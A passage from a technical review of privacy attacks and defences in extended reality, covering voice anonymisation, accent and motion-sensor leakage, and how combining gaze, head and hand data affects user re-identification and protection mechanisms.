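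Separate evidence comes from two of the 2026 baselines for several languages, which are nearly the same system. The first keeps a version of the speaker's pitch, loudness and timing, while the second generates them from the transcript. Averaged over French, Spanish, English and German, the EER was 11.8% for the first and 40.5% for the second. In English it was only 8.5% and 22.7%. The second system made the speech less expressive, and speech-recognition software misrecognised about a fifth of the words, so this protection would be hard to use in a conversation.

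Accents can also survive anonymisation. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026), in *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation*, used software to sort recordings into 13 accents of English. It was right for 57% of the original recordings and 28% of those anonymised with B4. For B5 it was right for 8%, which is no better than guessing, and it classified most recordings as North American whatever the speaker's real accent. After B4, the software recognised the accents of 62% of speakers from England, but only 2% of those from Malaysia or Singapore.

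An accent seldom identifies a person by itself, but it can greatly reduce the number of candidates. If three of an attacker's 100 suspects are Scottish and the anonymised voice still sounds Scottish, the attacker has three people left to compare. Speakers whose accents are rare in the group lose the most anonymity. Bakari and colleagues also modified B4 so that its synthesiser followed the written text more closely, which lowered accent recognition from 28% to 18%.

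They then tried a recogniser designed to identify speakers by rhythm, speaking style and accent instead of the sound of the voice. Neither this recogniser nor the usual one had been trained on anonymised speech. For B4, the EER was almost 50% with the usual recogniser, which alone would have suggested perfect protection, but 32% with the new one.

Wording is the least tested of these traits. Anonymisers repeat what the person said, including favourite phrases, names and stories, except where the recognition software makes mistakes. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues point out in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* that the words in an audiobook reflect the author's habits rather than the reader's. The VoicePrivacy recordings therefore can't be used to measure how well people's own choice of words identifies them in conversation. One entry in the Attacker Challenge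 was trained only on text, but the organisers found that it broke the rules by using an undeclared language model. Its success would be hard to interpret anyway, because the speakers were reading someone else's words.

### Whether some people stay recognisable

The EER is an average, so an anonymiser could score well on it while barely protecting a minority of people. Chandra and colleagues propose examining the right person's rank among all the candidates instead, and measuring in bits how much the attacker learns. With 40 candidates, guessing puts the right person first 2.5% of the time. If an attack does so 10% of the time, the person it ranks first is four times as likely to be the speaker as before, which is two bits of information. They found that one of the 2024 entries with an EER above 40% still left the original speaker near the top of the ranking in many cases.

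Dufour and colleagues looked for people who remain easy to recognise in all conditions. They tested 18 set-ups, combining two anonymisers, three recognisers and three lengths of probe (one, three or five sentences). In each set-up they listed roughly the quarter of people found most often and the quarter found least often. Most people were found either in nearly every search or in almost none, which might suggest that some voices are inherently recognisable.

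For nearly all speakers, however, the risk of being identified depended on the combination of anonymiser, recogniser and amount of speech. Of the 4,949 speakers, 87% were among the easiest to find in at least one of the 18 set-ups, but only five were among the easiest in all of them. Another 166 were always among the hardest. Hardly anyone would have stayed in the same group across all 18 set-ups by chance, so a few voices do seem to be consistently exposed or protected.

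Changing the recogniser altered the lists least. About 39% of the people on either of two "easy" lists were on both when only the recogniser changed, compared with about 29% when only the anonymiser changed. Changing the probe length had a similar effect to changing the anonymiser. The lists are somewhat rough, because many speakers tied at zero or 100% and a quarter can't be separated cleanly from the rest. *VoxAnon* (2026), a dataset designed to compare speakers more fairly, extends the approach to three anonymisers and four recognisers.

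These results make it difficult to warn individuals. A user whose voice is hard to identify in one test can't rely on that result, because an attacker with a different recogniser or a few more sentences of speech may be able to identify them.

### Anonymising a live conversation

Most of the systems in the competitions process a finished recording, but an anonymiser for voice chat has to start producing speech before the user has finished the sentence. Quamer and Gutierrez-Osuna built one with a delay of 230 milliseconds and a version a tenth of the size with a delay of 66 milliseconds (*End-to-end streaming model for low-latency speech anonymization*, 2024). Their later system, *DarkStream* (2025), runs on ordinary processors with a delay of a few hundred milliseconds.

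*Stream-Voice-Anon* (Kuzmin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts B4's approach to live speech. About 21 times a second, the system converts incoming speech into content codes from a dictionary of 8,192 entries, using only what the person has already said. It waits for a few more codes for context, then a language model generates the codes for the replacement voice. That voice blends the average of several real speakers' embeddings (90%) with random numbers (10%). Because it doesn't depend on the user's own voice, the system can prepare it before the conversation starts.

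On a laptop with a graphics card, the delay was 180 milliseconds. Longer delays made the words somewhat clearer, but privacy stayed about the same for delays between 130 and 440 milliseconds.

In October 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, presented a system with a longer delay. Instead of reducing the content to dictionary codes, it uses the internal features of a speech-recognition network, which hold more information about emotion. The table compares the three most recent systems using the attackers from the 2024 competition:

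| System | Delay | Words wrong | Emotion recognised | EER, recogniser trained on ordinary speech | EER, recogniser trained on anonymised speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 1.8% | 70% | 5.2% | – |
| DarkStream | 210 ms | 8.8% | 35% | 47.3% | 21.8% |
| Stream-Voice-Anon | 180 ms | 4.7% | 40% | 47.7% | 19.0% |
| LiveAnon | 500 ms | 4.3% | 44% | 48.8% | 32.3% |

All three systems appear almost perfect against a recogniser trained on ordinary speech, but an adaptive attacker is far more successful. Kuzmin and colleagues list a system for finished recordings that kept the EER at 45.9% against the 2024 adaptive attacker, so anonymising speech live appears to give considerably less privacy than anonymising it afterwards.

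LiveAnon's advantage also shrinks against a better attacker. Against the attacker from the 2026 competition, its EER was 18.0%, close to B5's in the same test. LiveAnon also delays speech by half a second, not counting network delay, so people would probably start talking over each other. Kim and colleagues also describe a version with a 340-millisecond delay.

The LiveAnon tests used one replacement voice for everybody. This would be awkward in a shared virtual room, where all its users would sound the same. Stream-Voice-Anon had an EER of 15.9% with a single fixed voice and 19.0% with a varied set of voices. Whether variety would help LiveAnon is unknown.

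Computing power is another obstacle. Stream-Voice-Anon can't anonymise speech in real time without a graphics card, and a standalone headset already needs its graphics processor to draw the scene. A user could instead run the anonymiser on a connected computer.

### Speech in the headset's motion sensors

Anonymising the voice or muting the microphone doesn't affect the headset's other sensors. A headset presses against the face, so the muscle movements and bone vibrations produced by speaking shake it slightly. In *Face-Mic*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed that the motion sensors pick up this shaking. A malicious program on the headset could read these sensors without asking the user for permission.

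The researchers first separated the small facial signals from the much larger movements of the head and body, then trained neural networks to infer the speaker's gender and identity and some of what the speaker said. The attack worked on four mainstream headsets, so it provides direct evidence about headsets, unlike the tests of voice anonymisation. However, it used vibrations rather than sound from the microphone.

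The attack would be much harder for another user who receives only the avatar's movements, because a stream of 90 samples a second can faithfully represent vibrations only up to 45 Hz, and the pitch of speech mostly lies above 65 Hz. A program on the headset can read the raw sensors, which usually sample much faster. Giving programs slower readings would remove most of the vibration from the voice, but the movements of the facial muscles are slower and could remain.

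## Combining signals, and what adversarial training adds

A headset that tracks gaze also tracks the head and hands, so an attacker who obtains one signal can often obtain the others. Of the 62 attack papers in the 2026 review by Ibragimov and colleagues, 30 used at least two kinds of movement, most often the head and hands. A 2023 review by Munilla Garrido and colleagues found that eye trackers played mainly a supporting role in the most accurate identification attacks, but gaze has since gained importance.

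An additional signal may contain information about the person that the others lack, and it may be unprotected when the others are protected. The evidence that attackers can switch to an unprotected signal is much stronger than the evidence that adding signals makes identification more accurate.

### One network for gaze, head and hands

Aziz and Komogortsev (2024) tested both possibilities in *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data*. They used OpenNEEDS, a collection of recordings from 44 people who freely explored indoor and outdoor virtual scenes and handled objects. An eye tracker inside the headset recorded gaze, and Oculus Rift equipment tracked the head and hands, all at 90 samples a second. The researchers kept data from the 38 people with two sessions of at least 15 seconds each.

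The researchers adapted Eye Know You Too, the gaze network described earlier, which reads five seconds of data at a time. Each sample contained 11 numbers: the eye's horizontal and vertical speed, three coordinates for the headset's position, and three for the position of each hand. They left out rotations and added no component designed to relate eye movements to head movements, so the network had to learn such relationships from the data.

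They trained a separate network for each combination of signals. Each time, they trained on three-quarters of the people and tested on the rest, then rotated the groups and averaged the four results:

| Signals | Rank-1 rate | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 62.5% | 18.9% |
| Head | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Hands | 42.5% | 30.8% |
| Head and hands | 65.0% | 19.2% |
| Gaze and head | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| Gaze and hands | 57.5% | 25.0% |
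| Gaze, head and hands | 75.0% | 19.4% |

Using all three signals gave the highest identification rate, but the EER was no better than for gaze or the head alone. Adding the hands to gaze appeared to make identification worse. An extra signal can do this when a network trains on fewer than 30 people, because it also adds accidental patterns for the network to memorise. The results varied between the four test groups, with standard deviations of 13 to 29 percentage points. Each group had only nine or ten people, so a single person could change the group's identification rate by at least ten points.

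Aziz and Komogortsev put the chance rate at 2.6%, or one in 38, but it was probably about 10%, because the network apparently chose only among the people in each test group. One of their results supports the higher figure. After they altered the gaze data, the network identified 10% of people from gaze alone, which would be almost four times better than guessing if chance were 2.6%, yet its EER was 47.2%, close to guessing.

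### Getting round a protected signal

For gaze, the researchers used the smoothing method that Wilson and colleagues tested, averaging over 1.2 seconds. For motion, they used the parts of MetaGuard that disguise height and arm span. They retrained the network on the altered data each time, as an adaptive attacker would.

Smoothing lowered the identification rate for gaze alone to 10%. MetaGuard lowered the rate for head data alone from 60.0% to 38.9%, but the rate for hand data alone rose from 42.5% to 54.4%. Aziz and Komogortsev suggest that the network relied on how the hands moved, which MetaGuard doesn't disguise. The increase itself is probably noise. With altered head and hand data together, the rate was 48.9%.

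The researchers then protected some signals and left others unchanged:

| Signals the attacker used | Nothing protected | Only gaze protected | Only motion protected | Everything protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and head | 62.5% | 70.0% | 57.2% | 32.8% |
| Gaze and hands | 57.5% | 45.0% | 73.1% | 43.1% |
| Gaze, head and hands | 75.0% | 72.5% | 48.9% | 40.8% |

When the attacker had all three signals, protecting only gaze lowered identification from 75.0% to 72.5%, a difference of about one person. The attacker didn't need a sophisticated way of combining signals, because unprotected head and hand motion alone was enough to identify 65.0% of people.

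The reverse attack seems weaker in the table. With motion protected and gaze unprotected, the network identified 48.9%, not much more than when everything was protected. Aziz and Komogortsev explain that protection altered nine of the 11 inputs, so the network probably learned to ignore the two that were still useful. But an attacker could discard the protected motion and use the gaze network, which would bring the rate back to 62.5%.

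An attacker also doesn't need to know which signals are protected. Someone with recordings of known people can test each combination of signals on them and keep the one that works best. A platform therefore has to judge its protection by how well that combination works, and strongly protecting one signal may barely reduce it.

The exact rates are less reliable than this general conclusion. Several differences in the table make sense only as chance variation. For example, the network did better with gaze and protected hands (73.1%) than with gaze and unprotected hands (57.5%). Smoothing may also protect less than it appears to here. In the sandwich game, an attacker who smoothed the gallery in the same way still identified more than half the players from gaze alone.

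### Twenty programs and four kinds of sensor

*BehaVR* covers more signals and more realistic activities, but only 20 people. Each used 20 popular commercial programs on a Meta Quest Pro, including VRChat, Beat Saber and a flight simulator. The programs ran on a computer, and the researchers modified the software connecting it to the headset to record everything the headset sent: head and controller motion, gaze, the positions and rotations of 26 joints in each hand, and 64 measurements of the face.

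Each person did the main activity of every program twice, usually for three to four minutes. Some people took longer than others, so the researchers divided everyone's recording from a given program into the same number of blocks. They summarised each block with the same five statistics as in the earlier motion studies. They trained models based on decision trees on the first session and tested them on the second, taking a vote over the blocks. With a separate model for each program and signal, the results were:

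| Signal | Lowest accuracy in any program | Highest | Average of the 20 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and controllers | 70% | 100% | 92% |
| Gaze | 70% | 95% | 83% |
| Hand joints | 35% | 90% | 65% |
| Face | 90% | 100% | 97% |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time, and each person accounts for five percentage points of accuracy. The usefulness of a signal depended on the program. Hand-joint data identified 90% of people in a chess program, where they picked up pieces, but only 35% in one where they mostly teleported from place to place. Facial data worked well in every program, and in most, five seconds of it identified at least 85% of people.

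The sessions may have been too similar for these rates to apply to another day. Each person took part for five to six hours in total, so the two sessions in a program were probably close together. Some of the most useful gaze features compared the directions of the two eyes. These comparisons are sensitive to the headset's fit, so a model that uses them may partly be identifying people by how the headset sits on their faces.

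The researchers also tested models on programs absent from the training data. When the new program was similar to those in training, the models identified 75% to 95% of people from head and controller motion, and 70% to 100% from the face. When it was of a different type, they identified 0% to 50% from motion and usually 20% to 65% from the face, though in some cases 85% or 90%. Facial data may therefore help an attacker track someone between very different programs, where motion alone often fails.

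To combine signals, the researchers trained a model on each one and pooled the models' votes. Combining gaze and body motion was up to ten percentage points (two of the 20 people) more accurate than the separate models. Combining gaze with hand joints added five to ten points. They tried these combinations only in programs where the separate models had done relatively poorly, so the gains don't represent all 20 programs. They left out the face, whose model was already so accurate that another signal could hardly improve it.

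*You Can't Hide Behind Your Headset* (Tricomi, Nenna and colleagues, 2023) used head, controller and eye data from two experiments. In one, 35 people controlled a robot remotely in virtual reality. In the other, 34 people used an everyday augmented reality program on Microsoft's HoloLens. The best F1 scores for identification were 97% in virtual reality and 80% in augmented reality. After analysing each sensor's contribution, the researchers attributed the difference mainly to the eye tracker, which only the virtual reality data included. The people, tasks and equipment also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much gaze adds.

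### How many people the gain represents

A better comparison keeps the people and the task the same and changes only the signals. Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues did this in *Toward Multimodal Privacy in XR*. Ibragimov and colleagues again used Eye Know You Too, with the first session as the gallery and the second as the probe. "Body" here means the head and both controllers, and none of the data were altered:

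| Recordings | People tested | Gaze | Body | Both | Gain over body alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenNEEDS | 38 | 52.6% | 72.4% | 80.3% | About three people |
| Chimera | 46 | 50.0% | 80.4% | 84.8% | Two people |
| Sandwich game | 26 | 61.5% | 88.5% | 92.3% | One person |

In Chimera, body motion alone identified 37 of 46 people, and both signals together identified 39. In the sandwich game, the numbers were 23 and 24 of 26.

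Such small gains could easily be chance. If gaze made no real difference, anyone identified by only one version of the attack would be equally likely to be identified by either. The combination would then be the successful version for a single such person half the time, and for both of two such people a quarter of the time. The evidence would be weaker still if other people switched in both directions and cancelled out. The combination did come out ahead in all three sets of recordings, which makes a real benefit more plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

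Identification rates differed between the two studies of OpenNEEDS, although both used 38 people and adapted the same network. Their rules for excluding recordings differed slightly. Aziz and Komogortsev identified 62.5% of people from gaze, 65.0% from head and hands, and 75.0% from all of these combined. Ibragimov and colleagues identified 52.6%, 72.4% and 80.3%, respectively. The difference between the studies for gaze alone, 9.9 points, is about as large as the gain Aziz and Komogortsev got from adding gaze to head and hands.

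The sandwich game has the highest rates but probably the easiest test. The researchers divided its 26 players into four groups, so the network apparently had to choose among only six or seven people at a time, compared with 46 in Chimera.

Chimera also uses artificial identities. Each of the 407 combines one person's gaze from GazeBaseVR with the head and hand motion of a Beat Saber player, and the researchers used 361 for training. They intended the pairing to represent recordings made so far apart that a person's eye and body movements no longer fit together as they once did. But the gaze and motion data each still differ between sessions only as much as they did in the original recordings.

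Because the artificial pairs combine signals from different people, success with one signal should be unrelated to success with the other. Body motion alone failed to identify nine people. Gaze alone identified half of the people overall, so it should have identified four or five of those nine. A network that always relied on the correct signal would have identified about 41 or 42 people, compared with the 39 actually identified. Better ways of combining the signals might therefore identify slightly more people.

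In real people, the signals are related. Someone who looks to the side, for example, usually turns their head too. A second signal could therefore help an attacker less, because it partly repeats the first. But the relative timing of eye and head movements may also differ from person to person, and an attacker could learn it only by using both signals.

Small pools may also hide the main benefit of combining signals. Suppose that, on body motion alone, one stranger in 1,000 looks more similar to the probe than the right person does. Among 46 people there will usually be no such stranger, so adding gaze can improve accuracy only a little. Among 10,000 there will be about ten. If gaze could rule out 19 of every 20 strangers independently of motion, fewer than one of those ten would remain on average.

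That example is too optimistic in assuming that gaze never rules out the right person. Aziz and Komogortsev's gaze network had an EER of 18.9%, so a threshold strict enough to exclude 19 of 20 strangers would reject the right person more than 18.9% of the time. None of these studies had a large enough pool to show whether gaze would be accurate enough to help much in one.

### Training an attacker against an anonymiser

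Researchers use "adversarial training" to mean several procedures, which could help an attacker in different ways. In one, an anonymiser and a recogniser train against each other, following the min-max objective described earlier.

*AnonyNoise* (Bendig, Schuster and colleagues, 2024) is an example from outside XR. It uses event cameras, whose pixels record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. These recordings are hard for people to interpret, but neural networks can still recognise the person in them.

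Their anonymiser adds random noise but decides how strong it should be at each pixel. If x is the original value and n is a random number, the altered value is

x′ = x + s × n

A small network chooses s based on the recording and the random numbers, so it can add more noise where the noise would hide identity and less where it would distort the action.

Training has three stages. The researchers first train one network, the recogniser, to identify people and another to recognise gestures or emotions, both on unaltered recordings. They then train both networks together with the anonymiser. Because the recogniser keeps adapting to the anonymiser's changes, the anonymiser can't succeed by exploiting a fixed recogniser's mistakes. Deep Motion Masking instead kept the networks that judged its anonymiser's output frozen. Finally, the researchers freeze the anonymiser and retrain the recogniser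 on its output, as an attacker could after the anonymiser's release.

They tested the result on gesture recordings of six people who were not in the training data. Apart from the first row, the figures come from networks retrained on the altered recordings:

| Recordings | Person identified | Gesture recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.3% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary noise, medium | 50.0% | 78.8% |
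| Ordinary noise, strong | 36.7% | 66.3% |
| AnonyNoise | 40.0% | 80.7% |

AnonyNoise hid identity about as well as strong ordinary noise but preserved many more of the gestures. An attacker who added a noise-removing network gained up to 11 points against ordinary noise but almost nothing against AnonyNoise. However, random guessing among six people would be right about 17% of the time, so an identification accuracy of 40% is still far from anonymous.

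The advantage was smaller in recordings of one eye from a head-mounted event camera, which are closer to XR. Among 20 people, AnonyNoise lowered identification from 72.5% to 25.0% and recognition of seven emotions from 77.1% to 55.7%. Strong ordinary noise lowered them to 32.5% and 55.0%.

This kind of training mainly benefits the anonymiser, but it could also produce a better attacker. The recogniser is trained on the output of many successive versions of the anonymiser to find whatever identifying clues remain. An attacker with the anonymiser's code could run the same training and keep the recogniser. That might help against an anonymiser whose settings change often. If the settings stay the same, training a recogniser directly on the anonymiser's output is simpler and may work just as well. Bendig and colleagues retrained their recogniser before testing it, so their results don't show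 whether adversarial training had made it stronger.

### Making identity features ignore the task

An attacker can also use adversarial training, without an anonymiser, to produce embeddings that identify the person but don't reveal which program they were using or which session the recording came from.

This requires three networks. An encoder E turns a recording x into an embedding. A classifier I uses the embedding to guess the person, z, and another classifier P uses it to guess the program, p. The objective is

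min over E and I, max over P: average of [ L_identity(I(E(x)), z) − λ × L_program(P(E(x)), p) ]

As before, each L is an error score. Training rewards the encoder for making the person easy to guess and the program hard to guess. An anonymiser has an objective of the same form, but it hides the person and preserves the action.

Suppose Ana and Ben both swing their arms widely in Beat Saber and hardly move them in conversation. An embedding that records how far the arms travel would place Ana's Beat Saber recording closer to Ben's than to her own conversation. The program classifier would use that feature to identify the program, so the encoder would learn to drop it and rely on something more stable, such as how Ana tilts her head.

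Accuracy fell sharply between programs in the Würzburg experiment and between weeks in the virtual classes, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Miller and colleagues recovered some of the loss between weeks by removing misleading positions, but they had to identify the features to remove themselves. Adversarial training could search for such features automatically, but neither study tested it, so the possible gain is unknown.

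Adversarial training can also remove information that identifies people. If Ana appears only in Beat Saber recordings and Ben only in conversations, hiding the program also hides whether the user is Ana or Ben. The attacker therefore needs training data in which the same people use several programs. Similarly, if every session belongs to one person, an embedding that reveals nothing about the session can't reveal the person either. The labels used in adversarial training have to describe something people share, such as the week of a course or the make of headset.

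PMR, the skeleton anonymiser, already contains an encoder of this kind. Carr and colleagues needed it to disguise skeleton data, but an attacker could use a similar one to compare people doing different things.

There are simpler ways than adversarial training to make a recogniser ignore the task. Nair and colleagues trained one of the judge models in Deep Motion Masking on pairs of recordings from different Beat Saber levels, so it couldn't recognise a player by the level. An experiment on adversarial training would have to compare it with such methods. Otherwise, researchers could credit adversarial training for an improvement that came from better-chosen training pairs.

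### Retraining on altered data

In many tests that researchers call adversarial, they only train an attack model on the output of a finished anonymiser, as in the adaptive attacks described earlier. The anonymiser stays fixed, so the two models aren't trained against each other. The name probably comes from computer security, where "adversary" means an attacker.

Retraining can raise identification because the recogniser stops relying on clues the anonymiser has destroyed and learns to use those that remain. Of the three procedures, retraining has the strongest evidence. It made attacks on MIRAGE and MetaGuard much more successful but brought no clear gain against Deep Motion Masking.

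Aziz and Komogortsev also used ordinary retraining, so their results show what an attacker can do with several signals and a recogniser adapted to the protection, but give no evidence about adversarial training in the narrower sense.

### Gaze, skeleton and speech together

An attacker might re-identify users much more successfully by combining gaze, full-body skeleton and speech data, and using adversarial training to find what stays the same about a person, than by using a single signal. Searches found no direct test of this claim, but they covered only preprints.

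The closest studies each lack at least one of the signals. *BehaVR* used the eyes, head, hands and face, the widest combination in the 2026 review, but not full-body tracking or voice. In *Toward Multimodal Privacy in XR*, Ibragimov and colleagues left voice and facial expressions for future work because users can turn these off and still control most programs. But users can't talk to anyone with the microphone off, so many will leave it on in social programs.

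*Co-Speech with You* (2026), a robotics paper, offers a hint about how voice and movement are related. It describes a system that generates gestures to accompany speech. Even when the system received only the audio, a recogniser could match the gestures to the speaker more often than chance. The researchers suggest that the rhythm and melody of speech carry some of the speaker's identity. The test involved only seven people and used generated gestures, so it is weak evidence of how well an attack on real users would work.

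If voice and gesture share clues to identity, adding speech to skeletal motion data would improve identification less than adding a completely independent signal. The shared clues might also let an attacker match a voice recording to a motion recording without having a recording that contains both.

A direct test would record the same people speaking and moving, with eye and full-body tracking, on at least two days. It would compare the best single signal, all three signals with ordinary training, and all three with adversarial training. Without the ordinary-training condition, nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the additional signals or from the training method. The test would also need a much larger group than those used so far, because a gain of four percentage points is about two people in a group of 46 but 40 people in a group of 1,000.

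Pairing recordings from different people, as in Chimera, would be an easy way to reach that size. But it would remove any connection between a person's voice, gaze and gestures, which such a test would need to measure.

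## Protecting gaze and body motion together

Because an attacker can turn to any unprotected signal, a headset has to protect both gaze and body motion. Even then, users may not have much privacy. When Aziz and Komogortsev combined gaze smoothing with MetaGuard, their network still identified 40.8% of people. In *Toward Practical Privacy in XR* (2025), Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues looked for pairs of mechanisms that work better. The final version, *Toward Multimodal Privacy in XR*, appeared at IEEE VR 2026, according to the University of Florida's *Privacy and Security in Eye Tracking*.

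### Fourteen mechanisms and their usability limits

The researchers tested four simple changes to gaze data: random noise, smoothing, rounding, and repeating frames to lower the sampling rate. For head and hand motion, they tested the same four changes, MetaGuard's method, Deep Motion Masking, and Deep Motion Masking combined with each of the simple changes. Counting "no protection" as an option for each signal, this made 55 combinations.

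Any of the simple changes, if strong enough, would hide every user's identity but make the program unusable. The researchers therefore set limits on the changes for each kind of program. They reasoned that accurate hand and gaze positions matter most in casual programs such as VRChat, where a short delay is tolerable, while timing matters most in competitive games such as Beat Saber.

For casual programs, the altered gaze could differ from the original by at most two degrees on average, and the altered body motion by at most 21 centimetres. They calculated the body displacement as

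d = average over all frames of ( |h − h′| + |l − l′| + |r − r′| ) / 3

Here h, l and r are the positions of the headset and the left and right controllers, and h′, l′ and r′ are the altered positions. For competitive games, the altered motion had to keep at least 80% of the original Beat Saber score. The researchers recalculated the score with software that simulates the game. For gaze in these games, they used the settings that Wilson and colleagues found to work best.

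These limits are loose. The two-degree gaze limit allows a shift of about seven centimetres at two metres, in addition to the headset's own error, which averaged 2.6 degrees in the sandwich game. The body limit is an average, so a headset displaced by three centimetres and two hands displaced by 30 centimetres each would just meet it. A hand displacement that large would cause a user to miss when trying to shake hands.

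The 21-centimetre figure comes from a 2020 study by Wentzel, d'Eon and Vogel of a technique that exaggerates the user's reach. The virtual hand follows the real one predictably, so people can learn to allow for the difference. They might tolerate much less displacement if it came from random noise. A Beat Saber player competing for a leaderboard place would be unlikely to accept losing a fifth of their points.

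### How Chimera pairs strangers

OpenNEEDS was the casual test, and the sandwich game and Chimera were the competitive ones. Chimera has 407 artificial people, each combining one person's gaze data from GazeBaseVR with a Beat Saber player's body motion. A program randomly paired everyone in GazeBaseVR with a different player. Biometrics researchers have long combined data from different people in this way when they lack enough people with both kinds of data.

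Because leaderboards keep recordings for years, Ibragimov and colleagues call this the toughest case for a defence.

That description is doubtful because the pairing doesn't make either signal older. The pairing removes one possible clue, the coordination between eyes and body, but unrelated signals also overlap less, which may help the attacker. It is therefore unclear whether the pairing makes the defender's job harder or easier.

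Chimera also can't show how players' eyes behave during the game. Its gaze data came from people who read, watched a film or followed dots with their chins on a rest, and its hand motion came from other people who were cutting blocks. Players usually look at a block before cutting it, and the interval between the look and the cut may differ between players. A mechanism that alters gaze and motion separately might preserve or destroy that interval. Testing this requires recordings of both signals from the same people, which the sandwich game provided for only 26 people.

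### The protected identification rates

The researchers ran the same attack as in their unprotected tests, but altered both the gallery and the probes. This represents an attacker who has or can produce altered recordings of known people. The table shows the share of people identified for the best pair in each set of recordings, and for each half of that pair alone. "Masking" means Deep Motion Masking.

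| Recordings | Protection | Gaze alone | Body alone | Both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenNEEDS | None | 52.6% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| | Gaze: smoothing | 27.6% | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| | Body: masking and smoothing | 52.6% | 21.1% | 33.6% |
| | Both of these | 27.6% | 21.1% | 26.3% |
| Chimera | None | 50.0% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| | Gaze: smoothing | 23.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| | Body: masking and rounding | 50.0% | 26.1% | 30.4% |
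| | Both of these | 23.9% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Sandwich game | None | 61.5% | 88.5% | 92.3% |
| | Gaze: smoothing | 26.9% | 88.5% | 92.3% |
| | Body: masking and rounding | 61.5% | 30.8% | 38.5% |
| | Both of these | 26.9% | 30.8% | 30.8% |

In the paper's main results, re-identification fell from 80.3% to 26.3% in casual use and from 84.8% to 26.1% in competitive use. The new casual pair is a clear improvement on MetaGuard with gaze smoothing, the pair that Aziz and Komogortsev had tried, which left re-identification at 46.1% in the new test on OpenNEEDS.

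An attacker doesn't have to use both signals, so the highest of the three rates in each row is the best measure of the protection. For the casual pair this is the gaze rate, 27.6%, slightly above the headline figure. The difference is much larger when only the body data are altered. Ibragimov and colleagues report that masking and smoothing the body motion in OpenNEEDS cut identification to 33.6% even with gaze unprotected. But, as in the test by Aziz and Komogortsev, an attacker could do better by ignoring the protected body data and using gaze alone, which would give a rate of 52.6%.

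Measured this way, protecting the body still matters more than protecting gaze, though by less than the combined rates suggest. In OpenNEEDS, protecting only the body lowered the attacker's best rate from 80.3% to 52.6%, while protecting only gaze lowered it to 72.9%. In the sandwich game, protecting only gaze did not lower the rate. Body protection matters more because protecting one signal can't reduce the attacker's success below what the attacker can achieve with the other signal alone, and in all three sets of recordings the body revealed more than the eyes did.

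### Two body mechanisms in sequence

The best pairs all alter body motion twice, first with Deep Motion Masking and then with a simpler change. The table shows the identification rates from body motion alone:

| Body protection | OpenNEEDS | Chimera | Sandwich game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 80.4% | 88.5% |
| Smoothing | 48.7% | 69.6% | 73.1% |
| Rounding | 53.3% | 63.0% | 69.2% |
| MetaGuard's method | 48.6% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
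| Masking | 37.5% | 41.3% | 46.2% |
| Masking and smoothing | 21.1% | 30.4% | 34.6% |
| Masking and rounding | 27.6% | 26.1% | 30.8% |

A likely explanation is that the two steps remove different clues. Deep Motion Masking replaces a person's movement style with another but must keep the movement detailed enough to look natural, so some of the person's own detail may survive. Smoothing removes quick, small movements, and rounding removes small differences in position, whoever they came from.

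The figures fit this explanation. In OpenNEEDS, masking alone reduced the identification rate from 72.4% to 37.5%, or 52% of its original value, and smoothing alone left 67%. If the two acted independently, together they would leave about 35% of the original rate, which is an identification rate of 25%. The measured rate was 21.1%. The same calculation for masking and rounding predicts rates of 32% in Chimera and 36% in the sandwich game, and the measured rates were again a little lower.

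Part of the gain from the second step also comes from adding distortion that the limits allow. Deep Motion Masking has no obvious strength setting, and by itself it changed Beat Saber scores by only 0.7% in tests by Nair and colleagues. A limit of 80% of the score therefore leaves plenty of room to degrade the motion further.

The better second step depends on the program. Smoothing averages each position with earlier ones, so a fast swing shows up late. This does little harm in a conversation, but in a rhythm game the sword reaches the block after the beat. Rounding adds no delay, which is probably why it did better under the limit based on game scores.

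### How close the rates are to guessing

The casual and competitive results, 26.3% and 26.1%, are nearly equal but come from galleries of very different sizes. The researchers split OpenNEEDS into four test groups, as they did with the sandwich game, so each gallery apparently held nine or ten of the 38 people. Random guessing would correctly identify one person per group on average, or four of the 38.

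| Recordings | People in each gallery | Guessing | Highest rate with the best pair | Compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenNEEDS | 9 or 10 | 10.5% | 27.6% | 2.6 times |
| Chimera | 46 | 2.2% | 26.1% | 12 times |
| Sandwich game | 6 or 7 | 15.4% | 30.8% | 2 times |

The competitive pair thus leaves much more identifying information in the data than the casual figure suggests. A network that picks the right person out of 46 a quarter of the time would be right far more often with only ten people to choose from. The rates for OpenNEEDS and the sandwich game are closer to chance, but such small galleries give little indication of how well the pairs would protect users in a larger group.

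The samples are also small. The 26.1% in Chimera is 12 people out of 46, and with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 40%. The researchers chose the best of 55 combinations using the same people on whom they report the result, which favours combinations that happened to suit those people. In OpenNEEDS, masking with repeated frames did as well as the winning body mechanism when judged by the highest of the three rates. All four combinations beat Deep Motion Masking alone in all three sets of recordings, which is good evidence for combining it with something else, but the evidence for any particular combination is weak.

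### The weak half of the pair

A more serious doubt is that every winning pair smooths the gaze data, and smoothing is easy to undo. In earlier work, Wilson and colleagues identified 55.1% of the same sandwich-game players from gaze alone when they also smoothed the gallery, and 69.5% when they trained a network to reverse the smoothing. Ibragimov and colleagues also smoothed the gallery, with settings from that work, but identified only 26.9% from gaze.

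The difference may come from the training data. Wilson and colleagues trained the earlier network on the large GazeBaseVR collection, while the later one apparently learned from the 19 or 20 players outside each test group. If so, the later attacker was much weaker than it could have been. Pool size can't explain the difference, because the earlier network had the harder task of choosing among all 26 players, while the later one chose among six or seven.

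An attacker with the earlier network could ignore the protected body motion in the sandwich game and identify more than half the players from their gaze, well above the 30.8% reported for the best pair. Reversing the smoothing might work on OpenNEEDS and Chimera too, and if so, the rates of about 26% would also understate the risk. A stronger gaze mechanism would probably improve these pairs more than a third change to the body data.

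### The XR Privacy SDK

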